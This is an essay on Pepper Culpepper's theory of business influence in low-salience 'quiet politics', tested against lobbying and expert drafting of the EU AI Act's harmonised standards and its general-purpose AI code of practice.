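# Culpepper's quiet politics and business influence over technical AI rules

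## Culpepper's theory and two rival views of business power

Quiet politics is a political science term for rule-making on issues that most voters ignore, where organised business relies on its lobbying capacity and on deference to its expertise. Pepper Culpepper, now at the University of Oxford, built a theory of business influence on this idea in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulate company takeovers. The book won the Stein Rokkan Prize for comparative social science in 2012. Culpepper comments on AI in his 2026 work on scandals, not in this book.

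Applying the book to AI is therefore an inference, though a fairly natural one. The European Union's AI Act sets broad duties for companies and leaves much of the detail to technical documents, which specialists draft in committees that few voters have heard of. If Culpepper is right about takeovers, business should do unusually well in those committees.

### Salience, quiet politics and noisy politics

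The theory's main variable is salience, by which Culpepper means how important an issue is to the average voter relative to other political issues. An issue can shape people's lives and still have low salience. Takeovers, for example, bring layoffs and reorganisations and undo bargains between workers and managers, yet Culpepper found that the public rarely pays attention to the rules that govern them.

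In noisy politics, an issue is salient enough that politicians expect voters to notice what they decide, and they adjust their positions accordingly. In the book's last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper writes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". His longer version is more careful: the more the public cares about an issue, the less disproportionate influence managers' organisations have over its rules. This does not imply that business loses every noisy fight.

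### How business wins quietly

In the chapter *The Noisy Politics of Executive Pay*, Culpepper expects parties of both left and right to defer to managers as long as voters are not paying attention. A party that wants to rewrite takeover law has to acquire expertise it lacks and then fight the managers' lobby, and inattentive voters will not reward it for doing either. He adds that parties do not keep to steady positions, since Social Democrats in the Netherlands, Sweden, France and Germany readily switched sides on corporate governance.

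Legislators and reporters who have not studied the inner workings of companies usually defer to managers, who know them better. Culpepper treats this deference, together with lobbying capacity, as the true source of managers' influence, and he explicitly ranks both above campaign donations.

Deference then takes an institutional form, because governments and stock exchanges hand awkward subjects to committees that include managers. The review essay *Quiet politics* highlights the book's British example, the Cadbury Committee, on which senior managers helped write the "best practices" that would govern their own behaviour. Members of such a committee can define the question before anyone argues about the answer. Ten years later, in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper wrote that firms appoint many of the experts on these committees or employ them as managers. He argued that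 this creates a bias towards business that nobody is likely to challenge on a low-salience issue, unless businesses disagree among themselves.

Technical complexity is distinct from salience. Complexity makes outsiders defer to experts. It can also keep salience low, because voters, journalists and politicians all struggle to grasp legal and technical rules, as Ibsen, Ellersgaard and Grau Larsen (2021) point out in *Quiet Politics, Trade Unions, and the Political Elite Network*. But a complex issue can become salient without getting any simpler. For example, the conflicts of interest of accounting firms were a specialist subject until the energy company Enron collapsed and made them a public one. Once an issue is salient, journalists have a reason to learn the details and politicians have a reason to take a position. Deference therefore depends partly on whether people would gain anything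 by mastering the subject.

Culpepper also sorts issues by whether formal rules, such as statutes, or informal ones govern them. Crossing that with salience gives four kinds of politics:

| | Informal rules | Formal rules |
|---|---|---|
| **High salience** | Bargaining between employers and unions | Contests between parties |
| **Low salience** | Governance by private interests | Negotiation within bureaucratic networks |

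Business is strongest at the bottom left, where public attention is low and no parliament has to vote. Ibsen and colleagues, who adapt the scheme to Denmark, relabel the columns "extra-parliamentary" and "parliamentary" because Danish unions and employers make highly formal rules without politicians. Their version suits technical AI standards better, since these standards combine features of the original informal and formal columns. Private bodies write them, but the AI Act gives some of them legal effect.

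### Takeover rules in four countries

A hostile takeover is the purchase of a company against the wishes of its managers. Culpepper's opening chapter, *Corporate Control and Political Salience*, contrasts the "active" markets of the United States and Britain, where hostile takeovers are routine, with the "passive" markets of continental Europe and Japan, where they were long extremely rare. From the 1990s, foreign investors pressed the passive countries to open their markets. Culpepper compared how four of these countries responded, tracing the steps that led to each outcome and interviewing pivotal actors in some of the cases.

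French leaders called for economic patriotism, but French managers abandoned the shareholdings that had protected their companies from hostile takeovers. Germany kept its protections, even though its chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, spoke openly in favour of hostile takeovers in 1999. *The Managerial Origins of Institutional Divergence in France and Germany* attributes the difference between the two countries to what managers wanted. Large French firms had decided in the 1990s to grow by buying other companies. Because the old protections were informal, their managers could dismantle them without going through parliament.

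Dutch managers succeeded in keeping their defences. The liberal party VVD, which was in government from 1994 to 2006, and the lobbies of institutional investors both pushed for reform, but *The Netherlands and the Myth of the Corporatist Coalition* records that a well-organised managerial lobby consistently defeated them.

Japan is the least clear case. The friendly long-term shareholdings that had shielded its companies broke down between 1996 and 2005, and takeover disputes moved to the courts. In *Managers, Bureaucrats, and Institutional Change in Japan*, Culpepper concedes that it was unclear how open the market had become, because bids were more common but hostile ones rarely succeeded. He was more definite about who had shaped the debate. According to The Japan Times' *Governance rules often spun by managers* (2007), he told a Tokyo seminar that business executives, with help from bureaucrats,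 had played a major role.

The outcomes differ, and in each country they follow the preferences of large firms' managers more closely than they follow the party in power. This match does not prove that managers caused the outcomes, which is why tracing how each one came about matters. France is the most persuasive case because company strategy changed first and the institutions followed, against the declared wishes of leading politicians. The four cases cannot show the effect of rising salience, because takeover rules had low salience in all of them.

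### The Peters Committee

The book's best illustration of a committee at work is Dutch. In 1996 the Amsterdam exchange and the VEUO, the association of companies that issue securities, agreed to set up a commission on corporate governance under Jaap Peters, a former chief executive of the insurer Aegon. Amsterdam Exchanges' *Members Of The Corporate Governance Commission* (1996) lists its members. The VEUO nominated three people, from Wolters Kluwer, Océ and Unilever. An investors' platform nominated three more, two from pension funds and a former director of the shareholders' association. An exchange official served as secretary, and the expert advisers included one from the accountants KPMG, but the commission had no union representative.

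Investors had as many nominees as the companies, but the committee's mandate favored the companies. The founding agreement called for a code within the existing legal system and limited the work on investors' rights to situations in which no takeover threatened. The exchange and the companies' own association had thus excluded the most contested subject before the committee first met.

The committee published its forty recommendations in June 1997, with market pressure as the only means of enforcement. The previous autumn, in *Aandeelhouders blijven onmondig* (1996) ("Shareholders still have no voice"), the economist Arnoud Boot had already dismissed the draft as vague and weak, and observed that companies had entrenched themselves further while the committee was sitting. Eurofound's *Corporate governance* (1998) found similar complaints that the final text did not go far enough, said too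 little about takeover defences and almost completely neglected labour.

De Jong, DeJong and colleagues (2000), in *The Role of Self-Regulation in Corporate Governance*, tested whether the recommendations changed anything. They compared the governance of listed Dutch companies in the five years before the report with that in 1997. They used Tobin's Q, roughly a firm's market value relative to the cost of its assets, to see which governance features affected value. Neither the features nor their effect on value had changed, and share prices suggested that investors expected little from the report. The test was early, since the report was only months old when 1997 ended. Still, the results are consistent with Culpepper's account that companies essentially ignored the forty recommendations.

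Scholars of finance treat the episode as a clear failure of self-regulation. Culpepper considers it a success for the managers, whose first priority was to protect their takeover defences. A weak voluntary code did that while giving the impression of progress.

Eurofound's account complicates this, because Dutch unions were also fairly supportive of takeover defences, and works councils usually sided with their own management against a bidder. A coalition of managers and workers could have produced the same result even though unions were absent from the committee, since managers had no need to bring in an ally who already agreed. The VVD's long failure is better evidence for Culpepper, because a governing party with organised allies still lost. In late 1997 the finance ministry proposed a bill that would have let a court order a company to lift its defences once a bidder had held 70% of the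 shares for a year. But by May 1999, as de Jong and colleagues note, the ministry was describing corporate governance as complex and wanted further investigation before any decision.

### Executive pay

Executive pay is Culpepper's high-salience case. It involves many of the same managers and the same claim to expertise as takeover law, but the public cares about it, so managers cannot count on quiet deference. The clearest later example comes from Switzerland. After Swissair collapsed in 2001 and revealed how well its managers had been paid, campaigners gathered the signatures for a popular vote against "fat-cat salaries". Business opposed the measure, but 67.9% of voters backed it in March 2013, as Morgan and Ibsen (2021) recount in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*.

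The comparison is a good one because so much stays constant between the two issues, but it does not fully isolate salience. The more salient issue is also the simpler one, since anybody can form a view of a chief executive's salary, while protective preference shares need some explaining. The comparison therefore does not show what happens when a complex issue becomes salient. This matters for AI standards because they would remain hard to follow even if the public became interested in them.

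### Two rival views

Culpepper places his theory between two others. The first is that of Torben Iversen and David Soskice, who argue in *Democracy and Prosperity* that business is politically weak in advanced capitalist democracies and that decisive voters, the ones whose support makes a majority, set the course of economic policy. They argue this partly because advanced firms depend on skilled workforces rooted in particular places, which makes the firms' threats to leave less credible than they sound. Their position can also explain the takeover cases. Voters who ignore a rule may not object to its results. They judge governments on jobs and growth, and a party that let managers damage either would lose votes at the next election. Culpepper replies that public attention is limited, so decisive voters discipline governments on only a few issues, and many of the issues that matter for running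 an economy are not among them.

Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson take the opposite view, that politics is organised combat in which concentrated resources generally win. They argue, in words Culpepper quotes, that "economic power transmutes into political power", which enriches the privileged further. Hersh, reviewing research on business elites in American politics, describes a significant strain of work that finds them dominant. The view's great strength is that it explains why business influence persists. Elections come round every few years and scandals pass, but a lobby with money and permanent staff is still there when officials draft the implementing rules. Farrell (2010), in *Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson*, an admiring review of their book *Winner-Take-All Politics*, credits them with a strong circumstantial case but finds no conclusive evidence for many of the causal links. Culpepper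 accepts that resources are unequal but denies that they settle every contest. He argues that the side with less money can win where it draws media coverage and public concern to an issue.

### What Culpepper revised in 2021

In 2021 the journal *Politics & Society* published a special issue on quiet politics in an age of populism, and Culpepper revised his account in a commentary on it. His book had concentrated on business associations. He now thought that individual companies, above all the technology giants, were becoming more important than associations, and that political scientists knew rather little about how single firms get the policies they want. The shift to individual companies does not always favour business. When the British government made clear after the financial crisis that it would impose structural reform on large banks, each bank began to fight for itself, and such division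 lets a government play companies off against one another.

He also gave more weight to structural power, which a company has even without lobbying. Governments depend on its investment, jobs or technology, so they anticipate how it might react to a policy it dislikes. Instrumental power, by contrast, comes from political action such as lobbying. The special issue's cases suggest that structural power belongs to particular firms more than to business as a class. For example, Hungary under Viktor Orbán protected its arrangements with German carmakers, on which its growth depended, but taxed foreign banks heavily.

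His third revision concerns the public's role. Attention restrains business only if people receive roughly the same news, and Culpepper worried that audiences were splitting into groups that hear different stories. He expects business to be freer to pursue its interests, even against majority opinion, where the media connect citizens to politicians less well. Populism, by contrast, works against business because voters who reject experts and elites are rejecting the source of its quiet influence.

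Morgan and Ibsen, the editors of the special issue, made a more basic challenge. They argue that salience is "socially constructed", not an inherent property of a policy area, and that people create or suppress it to suit their interests. In a March 2014 poll, only 13% of British adults put Europe among their top three election concerns, but within a few years Brexit dominated British politics. Culpepper grants that salience varies with context but insists that some issues, such as immigration, executive pay and income tax, are characteristically salient almost everywhere.

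The two sides are closer on technical rules. Morgan and Ibsen say that noisy politics becomes less likely as an issue becomes more technical, and they name technical standards as relatively unlikely to become highly salient. They add that people may deliberately try to change how salient an issue is. *Beyond formal politics* goes further and criticises scholars of business power for treating salience as a background condition when companies can try to change it.

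Businesses sometimes try to raise an issue's salience rather than lower it. Morgan and Ibsen describe how German banks turned the technical issue of EU capital requirements into a public cause by warning that small firms would lose credit, and won looser rules. Swiss business defeated an inheritance tax in a popular vote by warning that investment would leave. High salience removes the advantage business has when it is the only expert involved, but a united business community can still make people fear for jobs.

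### What each view predicts for technical AI rules

None of these authors set out to predict who would write AI standards, so what follows is inference from their theories.

Culpepper's theory implies that as long as voters rank technical AI rules as a low priority, companies will get most of what they want from them through committee seats and expertise. Where AI companies disagree with one another, the theory does not predict the outcome. If the subject becomes salient to voters, companies' advantage should shrink, though the 2021 revisions suggest it will shrink less for a company whose investment or technology a government badly wants.

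Hacker and Pierson's view implies that companies prevail whether public attention is low or high. Public anger might produce a law that sounds strict, but well-funded lobbies would then weaken its details. Iversen and Soskice's view implies that the rules would roughly match what decisive voters want, which probably means favouring growth and good jobs. Companies would do well only where their aims match those of these voters, and extra attention would change little because politicians were already serving them.

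Evidence that business dominates a quiet standards committee therefore does not favor either Culpepper's theory or Hacker and Pierson's, because both predict it. Their predictions differ only when salience rises. The same evidence counts against Iversen and Soskice only if the companies obtained something that decisive voters would have refused, which is hard to establish for a document most voters will never read. Counting seats will not establish it either, because investors and companies had equal numbers of nominees on the Peters Committee and the managers still got the result they wanted. So a test of these theories on AI has to examine who set the committee's task and how the finished text compares with what the companies asked for.

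## Who controls the writing of EU AI standards?

The European Commission decided what the EU's AI standards should cover and will decide whether the finished texts carry legal weight. The Peters Committee, by contrast, got its mandate from the stock exchange and the companies' own association. But private organisations draft the EU standards, and the dispute over business influence is mostly about that drafting.

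### From the AI Act to a presumption of conformity

Most of the AI Act concerns "high-risk" systems, for example those used in education, the workplace, critical infrastructure or the courts. Their providers must manage risks, govern their data, keep records and allow human oversight, among other things, but the Act describes these duties in broad terms. For example, it requires training data to be representative but doesn't specify how representative. This follows the EU's practice since 1985 of limiting product laws to "essential requirements" and leaving the technical detail to standards bodies.

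In May 2023 the Commission formally asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that bring together national standards bodies, to write standards for the planned AI Act. It issued an amended request in 2025, after the Act had become law. The Commission left out a third European body, ETSI. According to *Bias baked in*, an investigation by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, this was reportedly because US and Chinese companies had become dominant there.

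JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the EU's AI standards. These will be harmonised standards, which a European body writes at the Commission's request to fill in the technical details of an EU law. Experts in the committee's five working groups negotiate a text until they reach consensus. The draft then goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body and the national bodies vote. A formal vote normally follows.

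The European Commission compares the finished standard with the AI Act and with its own request. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the *Official Journal*, where the EU publishes its laws. Under Article 40 of the Act, citation creates a presumption of conformity, meaning that a high-risk system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. National governments and the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

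Companies are not required to use harmonised standards, but the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has pointed out that in practice using one can be the only way to demonstrate compliance. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that such standards "form part of EU law". They matter even more because most providers of high-risk systems will use them to assess their own compliance.

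### Why acceptable risk is a political question

The Act requires that the risk that remains after a provider takes precautions be "acceptable". Engineers can measure how much more often a recruitment tool rejects qualified women than qualified men, but measurement can't determine whether a gap of two percentage points is acceptable. That depends on how one weighs the harm to those women against the cost of a better tool. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho wrote in the letter that opened her inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

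Even definitions can decide such questions. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define risk to cover risks to an organisation's own objectives. An expert who worked on both the international and the European texts told Corporate Europe Observatory that this definition would have let companies balance profit against human rights. The draft European standard on bias reflects a choice about scope, since it covers only bias that the provider or user of a system did not intend. That limit may well be sensible for a technical document.

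Even a good standard has limits. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, observed that a company can complete every prescribed step for detecting bias and still sell a system that does harm. Consumer groups would prefer legislators to settle more of these questions themselves. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) proposed that the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board check that each relevant bill does not delegate lawmaking to standards bodies.

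### The case for business dominance

CEN and CENELEC don't publish the members of JTC 21 or the minutes of its meetings, so Corporate Europe Observatory built its own membership list. It searched LinkedIn for people who described themselves or their colleagues as members, and added a few names from conference profiles and similar pages. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from academia and think tanks, 13 came from civil society, and 29 fit none of these categories. Several insiders thought the list looked accurate, but Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm every name and acknowledged that the list was incomplete.

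This is fair evidence of a business majority but weak evidence that the largest technology companies dominate. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which had only one person on the committee. Nearly a quarter, around 13 people, worked for American corporations, and civil society had about as many representatives.

The argument about big technology companies therefore has to rest on procedure, where it is stronger. National bodies cast the votes, and a company with offices in several countries can join several of them. One expert recalled seeing people from seven countries raise their hands and voice very similar opinions, and then realising that they all had the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. They must present the position their national committee has agreed, but they also help to shape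 it. In the committees whose members Corporate Europe Observatory could count, companies were well represented:

- In France, industry made up more than half of the committee and civil society 4%.
- In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members came from industry.
- In Britain, which still takes part, more than half came from industry and two of 89 from civil society.

The four organisations that EU law recognises as representatives of small firms, consumers, workers and the environment can join the discussions but have no vote.

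Even fewer people take part when there is drafting to do. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people keep track of the drafting and that five at most write the text. Companies that already have an internal policy can offer it as a starting point. Drafting can also start from an international standard, and more than a third of the texts under development in JTC 21 closely resembled ISO and IEC documents. Corporate employees had edited six of the seven international texts that had a named editor. Much was settled before the debate began, as on the Peters Committee.

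Much of this testimony is anonymous, partly because the committee's code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who else attended or whom they work for. Sebastian Hallensleben, the committee's chair at the time, said on the record that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit groups, even when the non-profits mobilise everything they can. He also said that many participants prefer standards about best practice to enforceable requirements.

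### The Commission's defence

The European Commission replied to the Ombudsman on 12 February 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). The Commission argued that turning legal duties into specifications takes industry expertise and that companies are the main users of the resulting specifications. It rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because they would exclude anyone who works for a provider of AI systems. In making these arguments, the Commission defers to expertise in the way Culpepper describes.

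However, the Commission monitors the drafting. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21, including five from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. They explain the law and flag problems but do not vote or draft. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found faults in their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. For the final review, the Commission intends to rely on its own staff rather than consultants, which gives officials less reason to defer to outside experts.

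The Commission also pointed to who holds positions on the committee. Small Business Standards, which represents small and medium-sized firms, leads the working group on risk and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) chairs a group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. EU grants help pay for this, averaging €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC, though they cover all kinds of standards, not just AI.

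A questionnaire in spring 2025 reportedly found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The European Commission, however, conceded in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

### How both sides can claim a majority

The membership may have changed in the meantime, but it need not have. The 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample are enough to move the majority from one side to the other:

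| Treatment of the 24 consultants | Business | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Counted with companies | 78 of 143 (55%) | 65 of 143 (45%) |
| Counted as independents | 54 of 143 (38%) | 89 of 143 (62%) |
| Left out | 54 of 119 (45%) | 65 of 119 (55%) |

This is only an illustration, because the questionnaire reached a different set of people and may not have classed consultants as independents. But consultants are hard to classify, since a self-employed adviser with one large client could honestly tick "independent". Consultants do not have to declare publicly whom they represent, and Corporate Europe Observatory's sources suggested that large corporations pay some of them to speak in countries where the corporations have no office.

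Missing answers add more uncertainty. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that 146 of 195 eligible participants responded and cautions that they may not be representative. That 75% response rate is high for such a survey, but a majority of 146 could be as few as 74 people. In that case, the group's share of the whole committee could be anywhere from 38% to 63%, depending on the 49 who did not answer. The Commission did not say how far above half the group's share of respondents was. It also could not check the result against employment records because, as it told the Ombudsman, the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

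### Measuring influence instead of seats

Even an exact count of seats would not settle who has influence, as the Peters Committee showed. A business majority could fail to get its way if its members disagreed or the Commission refused to cite the text.

A better measure of influence would compare what companies asked for with successive drafts of the standard. A researcher would collect each firm's comments, record whether each one would make the standard stricter or looser, and check which were adopted in the next version. The researcher would need to do the same for comments from unions, consumer groups and Commission officials, because a firm may get what it wants when everybody else wants it too. The researcher would also need to check where the first draft came from. A company whose internal policy became the first draft would ask for few changes, so a study that looked only at changes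 would understate the company's influence.

Outsiders cannot make this comparison because CEN and CENELEC rules restrict working documents to participating bodies, but one episode allows a rough version. A Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage their AI. An expert who sat on both the international and European committees described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use it for the AI Act's quality-management duty, which requires providers to have a system for keeping their products compliant. Companies that already followed the standard would then have had little more to do to meet that duty.

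Hallensleben objected that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with organisations while the Act deals with products. The Commission also found that the standard covers risk to the organisation, whereas the Act covers risk to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it ruled the standard unsuitable. The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. The experts eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and departing from the standard elsewhere.

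This is the best available evidence against simple business dominance, because companies had a clear preference and lost on a point that mattered. It does not show how much they recovered in the line-by-line drafting. The same Microsoft employee also edited the European text. CEN and CENELEC separately put ISO/IEC 42001 to an enquiry as an ordinary European standard, but adopting it this way would not give it the presumption of conformity.

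The working group unanimously agreed on a draft of the replacement in October 2025, but in the enquiry that closed in January 2026, too few national bodies voted in favour, and those that did represented too small a share of the population. The enquiry produced 1,288 comments. This result suggests that research on business influence should examine the national bodies at least as closely as JTC 21 itself. But the vote totals do not show whether national bodies opposed the draft because it was too strict, too lax or badly written.

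### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. Anjinho opened an inquiry in September. She noted that the Commission had disclaimed responsibility for the standards and how the standards bodies wrote them, which was hard to reconcile with a 2016 judgment requiring it to subject their work to "detailed monitoring".

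In its reply, the Commission accepted the duty to monitor but held to its position on secrecy. It argued that a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites it, so the public's right to read the law does not extend to drafts, minutes or agendas. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. This argument is a problem for anyone who wants to know how the rules were made, because the public gains a right to the text only after the choices in it are final. The public enquiry partly answers that objection, but it comes late in the process and does not reveal who proposed what. In April 2026 Anjinho observed that the Court had not yet decided whether an overriding public interest could require disclosure of the process too.

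The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. Her decision, summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviewed their work before approving it, and was working to involve more of civil society. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the bodies more transparent, and suggested ways to do so. Two days later, her office led with that request in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

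The Ombudsman had to judge the Commission's conduct, and the ruling vindicates it. But the ruling has limited bearing on Culpepper's theory, because companies can write most of the text even when an institution follows every rule of good administration. The finding about substantive review is more relevant, since the Dutch managers were never constrained by a reviewer willing to reject drafts.

### Late standards and the high-risk duties

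The Commission had wanted the standards finished in 2025. On 30 September 2025, when it was clear that they would be late, the Technical Board of CEN and CENELEC, which oversees their whole programme, postponed new projects unrelated to the Commission's request. Two weeks later it asked JTC 21 to form small groups of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments. The board also allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if it had passed the public enquiry.

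Bertuzzi's *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts* (2025) called the suspension of the usual consensus process unprecedented and reported strong opposition from the specialists involved. Some critics thought the suspension broke the standards bodies' own rules. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) was milder, reporting that some experts had expressed concerns and that the committee's chair had drawn up a plan to take those concerns into account.

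It is unclear whom the shortcut helped. Choosing from experts who are already active favours organisations that can pay someone to attend every meeting, usually large companies. But dropping the formal vote means national bodies vote once instead of twice, and Corporate Europe Observatory considers those bodies an important source of corporate power. Judging which effect was larger would require knowing who was in the drafting groups and what they changed.

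By February 2026 the risk-management draft had gone to the Commission for checking before public enquiry, while the drafts on bias and data quality still needed work and had a target of mid-June. The Commission said it was concerned about the delay and was considering alternatives, which would have to be ready by the time the high-risk duties began to apply. It could issue guidance or write "common specifications", which the Act allows as a substitute for a missing or deficient standard, but it had no plans at that stage to write common specifications. *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission proposed changing the rules for all European standards, with clearer deadlines and a clearer role for common specifications. A credible threat to write the rules itself would give the Commission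 more bargaining power, because companies would no longer gain from prolonging negotiations.

It is unclear whether any of the companies delayed the work on purpose. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large technology companies welcomed the delay because they preferred to keep the work at the international level. There are also more ordinary explanations, such as the novelty of writing standards for fundamental rights and the difficulty of reaching consensus among so many participants. The companies' push for ISO/IEC 42001 did slow the work, but they may have wanted the standard without wanting the delay.

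Meanwhile the EU was amending the Act itself. The Commission's "digital omnibus", a package to simplify digital laws, included changes to the AI rules. ETUC, in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), did not expect these to affect JTC 21's work significantly. The Council, which represents national governments, gave its final approval to streamlining certain AI rules in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Companies benefit from extra time to comply no matter who made it necessary, so a postponement of the high-risk duties would not by itself be evidence of business power. The case for business power would be much stronger if companies had asked for the extra time before the standards fell behind, or if legislators had granted more than the missing standards required.

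## Did companies weaken the EU code for general-purpose AI?

No harmonised standards existed for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, when the AI Act's duties for their providers took effect on 2 August 2025. Providers can instead follow a code of practice, a voluntary document that sets out how to meet those duties. The code is a better test of business influence than the work of JTC 21. Its drafters published each draft, and companies filed some of their lobbying papers in Germany's public lobby register, so anyone can compare what the companies asked for with what they got.

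### What signing the code does

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

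Signing the code does not create a presumption of conformity, and under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signing does simplify a company's dealings with the regulator. The European Commission focuses on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it promised that for the first year it would treat those that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. They have to demonstrate compliance in some other way and might face more scrutiny, according to ITPro's *Meta isn't playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*.

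### How independent experts drafted it

Company employees edit some of JTC 21's texts, but they did not write the code for general-purpose AI models. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, appointed 13 independent experts to chair four working groups and write it. The experts, who included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, were not allowed to have a financial interest in the outcome.

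Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening session on 30 September 2024. By the end of the drafting process, the Commission counted over 1,400 participants, more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. Drafts came out on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline.

Model providers had extra access to the code's chairs through separate workshops in each drafting round. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that they were invited because they were the code's "main addressees". The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. The AI Office promised to give all participants the minutes.

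### The case that privileged access weakened the code

*Coded for Privileged Access*, written by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl in spring 2025, is the fullest case against the companies. It draws on interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Amazon, made up nearly half of the reported invitation list for the provider workshops. About 350 other organisations were limited to large online meetings, where participants submitted questions in advance and could not unmute themselves. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers said that only minor changes were still possible. Insiders also said that they never received the promised minutes.

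In a confidential paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. On 4 February 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, publicly called the code "unworkable and infeasible", as reported in Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"* (2025). About a week later, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, promised that the code would not create "any extra burden".

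The companies could also refuse to sign, and a code that no major provider signed would have embarrassed the Commission. One civil society representative thought the drafters would therefore give companies "enough to get them to sign". This resembles structural power in Culpepper's sense, because the Commission needed the companies' cooperation, though applying his concept to the code is an inference.

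Anselm Küsters, in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, likewise warned that major American technology companies had influenced the project and that it could merely legitimise what companies already did. The Commission's own pages document the unequal access, but this doesn't establish that the access changed the text. Corporate Europe Observatory published its investigation before the final version came out, so it could not assess that version.

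### The case against

Not all the companies liked the final code. Agence Europe reported that CCIA Europe, a lobby whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, called it disproportionate and complained that its copyright section "has worsened". Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The lobby's complaints are weak evidence of dissatisfaction, because lobbyists have a reason to complain about almost any rule. Meta's refusal is stronger evidence, because it gave up the benefits of signing.

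Providers and their associations also disagreed with one another, which makes it harder to credit them with a single victory. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, criticised the first draft in its comments, *EU AI Act*, for directing effort away from risks with better evidence. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft and Adobe among others, welcomed the final code's added flexibility and its protection of trade secrets, according to Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

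Some changes that helped companies probably also improved the code. The first draft would have required a company's safety report on a model to match what the company used for its own internal decisions. Respondents warned that lawyers might then insist on approving any research into systemic risks before staff could begin it. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues published in December 2024, the chairs explained why they had dropped the requirement. Instead, they asked companies to give the reasoning behind their decisions.

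The "key performance indicators" are a similar case. The second draft attached these measurable targets to many commitments, and Google objected that they set perverse incentives. The same drafters removed them all in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) and said they had sharpened the reporting duties instead. This was a clear win for Google, but perhaps not a large loss for safety. For example, one target was that 100% of identified risks should have a defined unacceptable level, which mostly measures whether a company has filled in its own document.

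The companies' main legal complaint, that the code went beyond the Act, had some support outside industry. Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), a legal commentary on the draft, made much the same argument. Business may still have influenced the code, but a change in the companies' favour is not enough to prove it, so the individual provisions need a closer look.

### Discrimination and manipulation

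The second draft listed five risks that signatories would always have to assess: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human oversight, large-scale manipulation and "large-scale, illegal discrimination". The digital rights group CDT (2024) had wanted a broader duty on discrimination, arguing that the word "large-scale" could lead companies to neglect harm to small minorities, whom discrimination law exists to protect.

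In papers to national governments, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for discrimination to be moved from the compulsory list of systemic risks to the optional one. The third draft made this change, and the final code kept discrimination off the compulsory list. Signatories must still consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, but each company decides for itself whether discrimination qualifies.

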